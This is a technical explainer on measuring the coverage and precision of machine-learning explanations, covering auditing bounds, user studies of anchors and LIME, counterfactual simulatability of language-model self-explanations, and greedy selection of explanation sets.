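Experiments with decision trees show how much data an accurate estimate needs. Dasgupta and colleagues trained trees on the Adult dataset and explained each prediction by its path through the tree, so the true score was always 1. The estimate was accurate with very few records for a tree with 64 leaves, but a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 records for the estimate to reach 0.9. If all its leaves were equally common, the formula above would give 0.88 for that many records, so rare explanations seem to account for most of the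 shortfall.

This also affects comparisons between settings of the same method. Raising the precision threshold for Anchors increased sufficiency, but it also increased the number of different rules, and the estimated consistency fell. Someone who looked only at consistency might conclude that the stricter rules were less reliable, when they were only harder to verify. Reporting both the score and how often explanations recur helps avoid this mistake.

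The theoretical guarantee asks for far more data than the experiment needed. According to a corollary in the paper, a method with $K$ possible explanations needs at most

$$K\cdot\frac{12}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac3\varepsilon$$

records for an expected squared error of $\varepsilon$. For 2,048 explanations and a typical error of 0.1, this comes to about 14 million records, compared with the 4,300 that brought the estimate within 0.1 in practice. The gap was even larger for the surrogates of Koriche and colleagues. On Adult, their guarantee requires about $10^{11}$ altered copies, while about 1,000 were enough in practice. Such bounds show what makes estimation difficult but are a poor guide to how much data to collect.

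### What an outside auditor can check

Sometimes the person measuring coverage has reason to distrust the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a company that screens job applications with a secret model and wants its explanations to make the process look fair. An auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their information, sees only a random sample of applications, with the model's decision and explanation for each.

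Each explanation consists of a region and a simple model for that region. Its coverage is easy to audit, because the auditor only has to count the applications that fall in the region. Its precision is harder, because the auditor needs enough decisions from inside the region. The auditor's aim is to estimate the share of explanations that are wrong about at least a share $\gamma$ of their region. With $L(x)$ for the local loss of the explanation for $x$, this is

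$$L_\gamma=\Pr_x\big(L(x)\ge\gamma\big).$$

The estimate may be off by $\varepsilon_2$, and explanations whose loss is within a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of $\gamma$ may count either way.

The auditing procedure splits the sample in two. It takes explanations from the first part and tests each on the records from the second part that fall in its region. It skips explanations with too few such records, and reports what share of the others exceed the permitted loss. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest local mass of any explanation, meaning the smallest share of the population that falls in an explanation's region. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the procedure succeeds with high probability if the number of records is at least

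$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}.$$

This is an upper bound on the data needed. The second term grows as $1/\lambda$, so if the smallest region becomes ten times smaller, the auditor needs about ten times as many records in total to get the same number of test records there.

Suppose that the auditor wants to find explanations with precision below 90%, treats anything from 85% to 95% as borderline, and accepts an error of ten percentage points in the final share of such explanations. This means $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon_1=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.1$. For 95% confidence, the procedure selects about 33,400 explanations and requires about 2,100 test records in each region. If the smallest local mass is 0.001, only one record in 1,000 falls in that region, so the auditor needs 2.1 million records to expect 2,100 there. The full guarantee requires about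 36 million records to make it likely that almost every region has enough. If every explanation covered at least 12% of the population, about 340,000 records would be enough.

The lower bound shows that some of this cost is unavoidable. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor gets the answer wrong at least a third of the time with

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)}}$$

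records, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. As the tolerances shrink, the exponent of $\lambda$ approaches 1, which matches the upper bound. The explanations in the proof are as simple as anchors: each region is a box, and each explanation gives the same prediction throughout its box.

Pooling thousands of regions can fail to make up for having very few test records in each. For example, every explanation at one company might be wrong on 10% of its region, while at another company half the explanations are wrong on 20% and the rest are never wrong. With one test record per region, the auditor finds errors in 10% of the regions at both companies. But the share of explanations with a loss above 15% is 0% at the first company and 50% at the second. Two records per region would reveal the difference, since both would be errors in 1% of the regions at the first company and 2% at the second.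 The proof uses more complex pairs that remain indistinguishable with more records per region.

Both bounds assume that the records are an independent random sample, so records only from people who complained about a rejection would not qualify. The lower bound also requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and $\lambda$ to be below $\varepsilon_2^2$, so it doesn't apply to a local mass of 0.001. It excludes populations concentrated on a few exact points, where small regions may be easy to sample. Because the lower bound is a worst-case result, a particular company's explanations could be much easier to audit.

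Another limitation is that $\lambda$ describes only the smallest region, which may belong to one unusual applicant. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, give a result for individual regions that applies to anchors. They estimate the average prediction in a region from the sampled records inside it. For yes-or-no predictions, this gives the anchor's precision. If the region has a mass of at least $\lambda$, the expected squared error with $m$ records is at most

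$$\frac{7}{2m\lambda}.$$

For a mass of 0.001 and a typical error of 0.1, this guarantees that 350,000 records are enough. A rougher calculation suggests about 25,000, because about 25 of them would fall in the region, which is enough to reduce the typical error of a share to 0.1 or less. Both figures are far below 36 million, but they are for estimating one anchor's precision, which is less demanding than classifying thousands of explanations with high confidence.

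Bressan and colleagues also give an upper bound on the share of people who have very small regions. Let $\alpha$ be the largest number of points we can choose so that none lies in another's region. At most $2\lambda\alpha$ of the population can have regions with a mass of $\lambda$ or less. If $\alpha$ is 10, at most 2% of people can have regions with a mass of 0.001 or less, so an audit that skips them misses few people. But with many features there may be room for a huge number of separate small regions, which makes $\alpha$ too large for the bound to be useful. They regard this as further support for the negative auditing result.

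### What access to the model would change

An auditor who can query the model can generate points inside a small region and run the model on them, instead of waiting for applications to fall there. In the example above, the auditor would need 2,100 generated points instead of 2.1 million real records. If the auditor can also see how the model works, a solver may be able to prove that a rule has no exceptions, leaving only the rule's coverage to estimate.

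The auditor would still need to know which inputs occur in practice, because real applicants may be concentrated in the part of a region where the explanation fails. Bressan and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the model completely cannot always estimate the averages for all regions, because the averages also depend on the unknown distribution of the data. Access to the training data, or to recent applications without their decisions, would help the auditor estimate that distribution.

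Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that audits of narrow explanations will need a third party with more access than applicants have, though they leave open exactly what kind. They also stress that passing such an audit is only a minimum requirement. A company could choose explanations that accurately predict its model's decisions but still mislead in other ways.

### Errors that a narrow interval can hide

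A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a misleading comparison or a sample from the wrong population.

A rule can have high coverage and precision merely because one prediction is common. Suppose a model accepts 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the rule "if the loan is below $30,000, the model accepts" covers 800 people and is right about 728 of them. The rule has 80% coverage and 91% precision, but the empty rule, which predicts acceptance for everybody, has 100% coverage and 90% precision. The 95% interval for the longer rule's precision is 88.8% to 92.8%, which includes 90%, so its advantage could easily be chance. By contrast, if the model rejects 40% of applicants, the two-condition rule for rejection raises precision from 40% to 95%.

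Duplicate records make a sample look larger than it is. If the 120 matching records are really 40 people who each applied three times with the same details, the precision is based on 38 of 40 people, and its interval widens to 83.5% to 98.6%. Duplicates can distort the estimator of Dasgupta and colleagues even more. If every film review appeared twice in the sample, highlighting every word would score 1.0 instead of 0.0, even though the copies add no information. A warning sign is having far fewer distinct people or documents than rows. But different people with identical details are separate cases and should stay in the count.

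A coverage estimate based on generated points can be precise but describe cases that never occur. Generating more altered copies narrows the interval only for coverage under the distribution that produced them. A large gap between coverage among the copies and coverage among real records is a sign of this problem, as when a rule covers 25% of the copies and none of 1,000 real cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suspect that image anchors have this problem. The composite pictures used to test the anchors are so unrealistic that the true local mass must be extremely small, however many composites the anchors cover.

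Finally, the population may have changed since the count. In the earlier count, 99 of 300 applicants who defaulted met the loan rule's conditions, as did 21 of 700 who repaid. Suppose the six exceptions, which the model accepted, were one of the 99 and five of the 21. If the economy improves and only 10% of applicants would default, but the two groups are otherwise unchanged, the rule's coverage falls from 12% to 6% and its precision from 95% to 89%. Both figures are outside their original 95% intervals, which account only for sampling error. The lender can detect the fall in coverage by counting how many new applicants meet the conditions. To detect a change in precision, it also has to check the model's decisions on those applicants, because precision can change even when coverage doesn't.

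A shift can affect whole methods as well as single rules. In the split of the Adult test data described earlier, Dasgupta and colleagues put each person who earned $50,000 or less in the first group with a probability of 0.75, and each person who earned more with a probability of 0.25. Everybody else went into the second group. The researchers simplified the explanations from SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals so that some would recur. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885). Over five repetitions, the average consistency of all four methods differed between the groups.

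Some of the difference between the groups would arise with any method. If the model's predictions had the same proportions as the true incomes, explanations assigned at random would have a consistency of about $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ in the first group and 0.50 in the second. A score of 0.885 in the second group is therefore further above chance than 0.934 in the first. But the imbalance in predictions can't by itself explain why the best method differed between the groups, because all four methods were tested on the same people in each group. Dasgupta and colleagues advise against using an explanation method in practice without first testing it on the population it will serve.

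## Whether readers apply an explanation to the right cases

Even if a lender measures a rule's coverage correctly, readers may apply the rule to the wrong people. Suppose a reader sees the two-condition loan rule and then the files of 100 new applicants, 12 of whom meet both conditions. For each applicant, the reader predicts the model's decision or answers "I don't know".

| | Meet the conditions | Don't meet them | Total |
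|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Reader makes a prediction | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Prediction matches the model's | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The rule's coverage is 12%, but its perceived coverage, the share of cases for which the reader makes a prediction, is 40%. Human precision is the share of those predictions that match the model's, here 28/40, or 70%. If $r_j$ is 1 when the reader makes a prediction for case $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_j$ is that prediction, then

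$$\text{perceived coverage}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n r_j, \qquad \text{human precision}=\frac{\sum_j r_j\,\mathbf 1[h_j=f(z_j)]}{\sum_j r_j}.$$

This reader was right every time the rule applied and gave the right answer, but hardly better than chance when it didn't apply. The two totals don't show this difference, so a test should also record which cases the explanation actually covers. The test also needs new cases, because an explanation may give away the answer for the input it explains. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes predicting the output for that input from predicting it for a changed input.

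### The 2018 study with 26 students

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a test with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student saw ten of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Each student did this for both the Adult data and the records of prison releases, seeing anchors for one and LIME explanations for the other. They then predicted how another model would answer 20 questions about each of two pictures, before and after seeing an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to make a prediction only when very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

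Each cell in the table gives perceived coverage first and human precision second.

| Task | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one explanation | 79.6% / 54.8% | 89.2% / 68.3% | 43.1% / 100.0% |
| Adult, two explanations | | 78.5% / 89.9% | 62.3% / 87.4% |
| Prison releases, one explanation | 63.5% / 83.1% | 55.4% / 98.1% | 24.6% / 97.8% |
| Prison releases, two explanations | | 63.1% / 72.9% | 45.4% / 95.8% |
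| First picture | 39.8% / 61.5% | 71.5% / 57.5% | 31.9% / 93.0% |
| Second picture | 30.8% / 68.4% | 54.2% / 76.3% | 27.3% / 98.9% |

On the Adult data, students without an explanation were confident enough to predict 80% of cases but were right only slightly more than half the time. One LIME explanation made them more accurate and more willing to predict, but they were still wrong almost a third of the time. With one anchor, they made roughly half as many predictions, all of them correct. For the first picture, a LIME explanation nearly doubled the number of predictions but slightly lowered precision.

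Students did not always do better with anchors than with LIME. After one explanation on the prison data, their precision was almost the same with both methods, but they made more than twice as many predictions with LIME. After two explanations on the Adult data, they had slightly higher precision and higher perceived coverage with LIME.

Multiplying the two figures gives the approximate share of all cases that students predicted correctly. After one explanation on Adult, this share was 61% with LIME and 43% with an anchor, and it was also higher with LIME in the other five comparisons. But students with LIME predicted about 28% of the Adult cases wrongly, compared with none for students with an anchor. Which result is better depends on how much worse a wrong prediction is than no prediction.

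Students predicted faster with anchors. On the Adult data, they took an average of 13 seconds per prediction after seeing one anchor and 28.5 seconds after seeing one LIME explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The two who did not expect this were still more precise with anchors.

### What the study leaves open

The samples were small. The percentages for the tabular data are consistent with 13 students per method, or 130 cases after each round of explanations. The 97.8% precision for anchors on the prison data therefore comes from about 32 predictions. If 31 of 32 independent predictions were right, the 95% interval would run from 84% to 99%, and the real interval is probably wider because predictions by the same student are not independent. LIME's lead of 2.5 points on Adult could easily be due to chance. LIME's precision on the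 prison data fell from 98.1% to 72.9% after the second explanation, which suggests that results may depend heavily on which explanations students happen to see.

The instruction to predict only when very confident probably lowered perceived coverage for both methods, and students may have differed in what they counted as very confident. Someone who would act on a hunch at work might have chosen "I don't know" in the study. The study is therefore better evidence of how often confident readers are wrong than of how widely people apply explanations in practice.

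The paper also doesn't give the share of test cases that met the anchors' conditions. Students made predictions for 43% of Adult cases, but the average anchor in the simulated-user experiment covered only 8% to 11%. Either the students saw unusually broad anchors or they also made predictions for cases outside them. Broad anchors are plausible, since *Nothing Else Matters* describes two rules that together cover 65% of the Adult data. But the students had also seen ten predictions before the first explanation, which may have helped them predict cases outside the anchors.

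### How readers fill in a missing boundary

When an explanation doesn't state its scope, readers tend to assume one. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants studied explanations of a model's decisions about individual applicants. They usually understood what an explanation directly showed. But when they wanted to know something it didn't cover, they made assumptions about how the explanation worked and used them to infer an answer, rarely concluding that the information was missing.

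One of the explanations was a curve showing how the prediction for a single applicant changes as one feature changes. Participants applied the trend to other applicants because they assumed that the model responds to a feature in the same way for everyone. That assumption is correct for a model that adds up the separate effects of its features, but not for one in which features interact. For example, a higher income might lower the predicted risk of a small loan but not of a large one, and the curve for someone with a small loan would not show this.

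Readers may also apply an explanation of one model to another. In an early study for *Transferable XAI* (2026), 16 university students saw explanations for one prediction task and then had to understand predictions for another, such as heart disease. One student did mental arithmetic with the factors from the first task, although the second task had different factors. Students who received explanations for both tasks found it a burden to remember both sets. This study and *Explanation Navigator* both show how readers come to apply explanations too broadly, but neither measured how often they do.

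### Explanations in ordinary language

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, but these rarely include a limit on which cases the explanation applies to. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced a way to test such expectations. They measure what they call counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to related inputs.

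The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes follow-up questions that it should allow a reader to answer.
3. People judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each follow-up question. If it doesn't, the question is dropped.
4. The original model answers the remaining questions, and the experimenters compare its answers with what people expected.

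In one example, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find there.

Let $C^*$ be the set of follow-up questions that the explanation allows people to answer, $h(x')$ the answer they expect to question $x'$, and $f(x')$ the model's actual answer. The two scores are

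$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf 1[h(x')=f(x')], \qquad \text{generality}=1-\frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x',x''\in C^*\\x'\neq x''}}\alpha(x',x''),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are, for instance by how many words they share. Precision is the human precision from the student study, with dropped questions in place of "I don't know".

People don't always agree on whether an explanation applies. In another example, a model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human is that monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought they could infer from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it could compare lifespans again. Others disagreed, because the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to accept only answers that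 follow from the explanation and common sense, and required them to pass a qualification test. Agreement was still only moderate on factual questions (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and lower on a second task (0.27). The strict instructions make the scores more reproducible, but they also exclude the inferences ordinary readers make when they carelessly extend an explanation to new cases.

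### How this generality differs from coverage

Generality in this sense is the variety of questions that an explanation lets people answer. "Humans do not consume meat" has more varied consequences than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it should score higher. It should also have higher coverage in most collections of questions, but a more general explanation can have lower coverage in some.

Suppose the similarity score is the share of distinct words that two questions have in common, ignoring words such as "can" and "a". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three words, so their generality is 0.67. "Can penguins fly?" and "Is a penguin capable of flight?" share none if the program treats singular and plural as different words, so their generality is 1, even though they ask the same thing. Chen and colleagues also use a similarity score based on meaning, which should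 reduce this problem.

A more basic difference is that generality has no reference population. A language model wrote the follow-up questions to suit the explanation, so the score would be the same whether such questions make up a tenth of what users ask or a millionth. The share of follow-up questions that people could answer, 59% for factual questions, does not measure coverage either, because the questions were meant to be answerable. To measure coverage, one could take 1,000 real questions from users and count how many the explanation answers. If "all birds can fly" answered three of them, its coverage would be 0.3%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the generated questions, and say that users and developers should decide which distribution matters to them.

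### Precision without a comparison group

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. The first was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In the second, the models had to choose which of two replies to an online post people preferred. Each model gave its reasoning either before or after its answer.

| Model and explanation | Precision, factual questions | Precision, choosing replies |
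|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, answer first | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, answer first | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Readers of GPT-4's explanations would be wrong about nearly one in five factual follow-up questions that the explanations seemed to settle. Explanations that people found more plausible were not noticeably more precise (correlation about 0.02). Generality and precision were also almost unrelated (correlations between −0.01 and 0.05), so broad explanations were about as reliable as narrow ones on the questions they seemed to settle.

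These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody predicted the answers without seeing an explanation. Someone who knows that pigs can't fly can often guess how GPT-4 will answer a question about that.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain amounts to about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. In one case, a volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Volunteers had to answer yes or no even when they had no idea, so the study measured accuracy over all questions,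 not how many questions they thought the explanation applied to.

Hong and Roth also used language models as readers, and these could decline to answer. The paper's main accuracy score counts an unanswered question as wrong, so it can rise because a reader has learned something or only because the reader has become more willing to guess. When GPT-3.5 Turbo read GPT-3.5's step-by-step explanations, its accuracy score rose from 48% to 71%. The share of GPT-4's follow-up questions that it attempted rose from 62% to 94%, but its precision on those it attempted fell slightly, from 76.9% to 75.7%. A stronger reader, GPT-4.1, improved on both measures when it read GPT-4's after-the-fact explanations of its answers. It attempted 91% of the questions instead of 75%, and its precision rose from 83.5% to 88.6%.

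### Newer models and real records

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results for self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, such as heart patients and bank customers, and the paired records differ in at most two features. The seventh contains moral dilemmas. Using real records avoids follow-up questions that a language model has tailored to the explanation.

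Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case in a pair, with and without its explanation of the first. Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, so its score is 35%. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

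The explanations helped partly by showing readers when an answer would carry over to cases they would otherwise have excluded. When the model's answer stayed the same, readers without an explanation wrongly expected it to change 17% to 39% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%.

The explanations helped less when the two records differed more. In a separate test of the model Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues allowed the records to differ in up to one, three or five features, and the score fell each time the limit rose. An explanation that helps with a nearly identical patient may therefore be less useful for a moderately different one.

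Some explanations seemed to mislead all readers. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong in about 6% to 15% of cases despite having the explanation. (Some of these cases may have been difficult anyway, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor was right without it.) In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it swerved, even though its stated principle also applied to that case.

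A sensible account of why somebody might give an answer provides most of the help, and the model's own explanation adds a little more. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families.

### Open-ended answers

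Predictions are harder to score when the answer is a paragraph rather than yes or no. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped readers predict the summaries, but left much more room for improvement on the medical suggestions. The paper suggests that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

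*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies unusual model behaviour in response to ordinary user prompts. Its system, CHIVE, edits a prompt, collects about 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". A plausible explanation is that the names misled the model, and the edits show how widely this explanation applies.

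| Names of the two inputs | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max and min | 87% |
| upper and lower | 57% |
| range and offset | 20% |
| a and b | 3% |

A reader given only the sentence "the names misled the model" could not tell whether it applies to the names "upper" and "lower". The table helps show which names the explanation applies to, but only among those the system tried.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether models' own explanations help readers predict the effects of such edits. The readers were five language models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. With explanations from two Qwen models, they predicted no better than when they read only the original conversation. The researchers also trained the Qwen models to produce explanations like CHIVE's, including proposed edits. These explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less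 accurate, because they were confident and specific but often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. When a model classifies a patient from a dozen listed features, a useful explanation can mention most of the features that might change in the next case. In an open-ended conversation, any word could change, and the explanation may not mention the one that matters.

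## Choosing a few explanations that together cover a dataset

A lender could generate an explanation for each of 1,000 applicants, but an auditor who wants to understand the whole model is unlikely to read them all. Coverage figures can help the auditor choose a few explanations that together apply to most applicants.

### Greedy selection

The coverage of a set is the share of the reference population to which at least one of its explanations applies. If $A_i(z)$ is 1 when explanation $i$ applies to point $z$ and 0 otherwise, the coverage of a set $S$ over $n$ points is

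$$\mathrm{cov}(S)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i\in S}A_i(z_j).$$

Each point counts only once, however many explanations apply to it. Two broad explanations that apply to nearly the same points therefore cover little more than either one alone. The table shows this for ten points and four explanations.

| Explanation | Points it covers | Total | New points after A | New points after A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
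| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | | |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 3 | |
| D | 6, 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two largest explanations, A and B, together cover only seven points. A greedy procedure also starts with A, but then takes C because it adds the most new points. A and C cover nine points, and D adds the last one. The procedure never chooses B, even though it is the second largest. *GnnXemplar* (2025) relies on the same effect to choose representative examples for explaining models of networks. Picking one of two near-duplicates makes the other less useful.

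Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set. Suppose one explanation covers points 1 to 5, another covers 6 to 10, and a third covers 3 to 8. Greedy selection picks the third first because it covers the most points, and adding either of the others brings the total to only eight. The first two together would have covered all ten. But comparing every possible set is impractical, since there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten explanations from 1,000, whereas greedy selection needs at most 10,000 comparisons.

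It also has a guarantee. With $k$ choices, the greedy set covers at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k\ \ge\ 1-\frac1e\approx 63\%$$

of the number of points that the best set of $k$ explanations covers. This is 75% for two explanations and 65% for ten. To see why, suppose the best set covers $m$ points and the greedy set has covered $c$ so far. The $k$ explanations in the best set would together add at least $m-c$ points, so at least one of them would add $(m-c)/k$ or more. The greedy choice adds at least as many as that one. Each choice therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. The guarantee is relative to the best available set, so if the best ten explanations cover only 40% of the data, it promises just 26%.

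Maximizing coverage can also lower precision. Suppose two rules for rejection each match 100 applicants. Both are right about the same 95, but each is wrong about a different five. Adding the second rule to the first raises coverage by five people, all of whom the model accepted, so precision falls from 95% to 90%. We can avoid this by counting only the new points that an explanation is right about.

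### Choosing anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues used greedy selection for anchors and called it submodular pick. "Submodular" refers to diminishing returns, meaning that an explanation never adds more newly covered points to a set than it would to a subset of that set. They generated an anchor for each validation record, chose anchors to cover as many of those records as possible together, and measured coverage on separate test data.

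For boosted trees trained on the prison-release records, one anchor covered 4.8% of test cases on average. Ten chosen anchors together covered about 50%, leaving the other half without an explanation. The chosen anchors must have been broader than average, because ten average anchors could cover at most 48% even without overlap. With submodular pick, anchors covered more cases than LIME explanations at the same precision.

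### Choosing surrogates

A surrogate has no conditions to check, so Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, count a record as covered if at least one surrogate in the set comes close enough to the model's output:

$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac1n\Big|\Big\{j:\min_{i\in S}\ell\big(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\big)\le\varepsilon\Big\}\Big|,$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of surrogate $g_i$ on record $x_j$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error. The method first generates several hundred local surrogates and applies each to every record. It then chooses a few greedily, either for coverage, for a low average error, or for a balance of the two.

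One test used four clusters of artificial data, each with its own linear rule, and the method found four surrogates that closely matched these rules. The experimenters also tested it on 12 datasets, including Adult, and for many of these, about five surrogates were as accurate on held-out records as the full set of 500. The version that maximized coverage had larger errors than the other two, and the balanced version covered almost as many records. The greedy sets were also much closer to the best possible sets than guaranteed.

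The formula uses the most accurate surrogate for each record, but someone with a new record can't know which one that is without running the model. Seppäläinen and colleagues therefore use the surrogate of the most similar training record. On Adult, a single linear model covered only about 60% of records, but its average error on held-out records was lower than that of the full sets of local surrogates. One likely reason is that an accurate surrogate often existed but the nearest training record had a different one.

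A larger set also has more chances to be right by coincidence. In the earlier comparison on handwritten digits, a linear model with random weights was close enough to the classifier for about 25% of images. With five such models, at least one would be close enough for about 76% of images if their successes were independent. The coverage of a set of surrogates should therefore be compared with that of an equally large random set. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared their sets with randomly chosen local explanations, a stronger baseline than random weights, and found that the randomly chosen ones had larger errors.

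### Choosing concepts for image classifiers

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* applies greedy selection to explanations that are lists of concepts, such as "harbour" for a photograph that the model classifies as a ship. A list is a sufficient explanation if the model's prediction stays the same when the researchers erase every other concept from its internal representation of the image. They collected explanations for sets of up to 700 images on which the model behaved the same way, such as cars that it classified correctly. One of their procedures also tests whether an explanation found for one image works for the others in the set.

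For each of the four behaviours the study reports in detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one method of erasing concepts. The next-best methods needed up to ten. Most explanations covered only a few images each, and explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones.

Full coverage is easier to reach here than with anchors because each image has many explanations. For the correctly classified cars, one procedure found an average of 548 sufficient explanations per image, and an image counts as covered if any of them is in the chosen set. The researchers also measured coverage on the same images that had supplied the explanations. Separately, they split the images in half and found that the most frequent explanations were mostly the same in both halves.

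Some of the explanations with the highest coverage made little sense. For satellite images of annual crops, the top five included "fairy" and "coal". The model may rely on strange cues, or the method may be translating the model's internal representation into the wrong words, and coverage doesn't show which.

### Reusing a stored explanation

A lender can store a surrogate with its trust region and reuse the surrogate for any new applicant who falls inside the region, without querying the model again.

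Dhurandhar and colleagues measured the reduction in explanations and queries on home-equity credit applications with 23 features. They took random subsets containing 10% to 100% of the data and counted how many records needed their own LIME explanation and trust region before the regions covered all the rest. If a record fell in several regions, they picked one of those regions at random. They needed about a tenth as many explanations and less than 20% of the queries LIME would normally use. LIME makes 5,000 queries per explanation by default, so explaining 1,000 applicants would take under one million queries instead of five million.

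Finding a region also takes queries. With ten tests of up to 1,000 queries each, an explanation and its region can take 15,000 queries, three times as many as the explanation alone. Reuse then saves queries only if each stored explanation serves more than three applicants on average. A stricter fidelity threshold than the experiment's 0.75 would also reduce the saving.

### Changes that work for several people

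A counterfactual explanation can apply to other people if we treat it as a change to an application, such as "ask for $6,000 less". The change applies to another rejected applicant if it would get that person accepted too. Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, define the coverage of a set of changes $\mathbb C$, which they also call effectiveness, as

$$\mathrm{eff}(\mathbb C)=\frac{\big|\{x\in R: f(a(x))=\text{accept for some }a\in\mathbb C\}\big|}{|R|},$$

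where $R$ is the group of rejected applicants and $a(x)$ is application $x$ after change $a$. Accepted applicants don't count.

The best single change to recommend to a group may not be the best change for anyone in it. Suppose a model accepts only people with a credit score of at least 650 who ask for at most $10,000. One applicant has a score of 630 and wants $9,000, so the smallest sufficient change is 20 more points. Another has a score of 700 and wants $13,000, and only needs to ask for $3,000 less. Neither change would get the other applicant accepted. Making both changes would get both applicants accepted, but each would make one change they didn't need. The lender could instead publish the two changes separately and let applicants choose, but this makes the list longer.

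Kavouras and colleagues therefore look for shared changes directly. Their method divides rejected applicants into many small clusters and finds several possible changes for the centre of each. It then merges clusters with similar applicants or similar changes until the desired number remains, and selects one change for each remaining cluster.

A fixed change can make some people change more than they need to, even when everyone needs to improve the same feature. If three applicants need 10, 20 and 80 more points, the only fixed change that helps all three is 80 points. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) proposes using the same direction of change for everyone but letting its size vary. The average increase is then about 37 points instead of 80, but each applicant needs to find out how large their own increase must be.

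*Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) compares both approaches with its own method, which also lets the size vary. The table shows the proportion of predictions that each method reversed with one shared change or direction.

| Dataset | Same change (GLANCE) | Same direction (GLOBE-CE) | Same direction (Furman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 97% | 100% | 100% |
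| Two interlocking crescents | 68% | 100% | 91% |
| Wines | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 30% | 0% | 100% |

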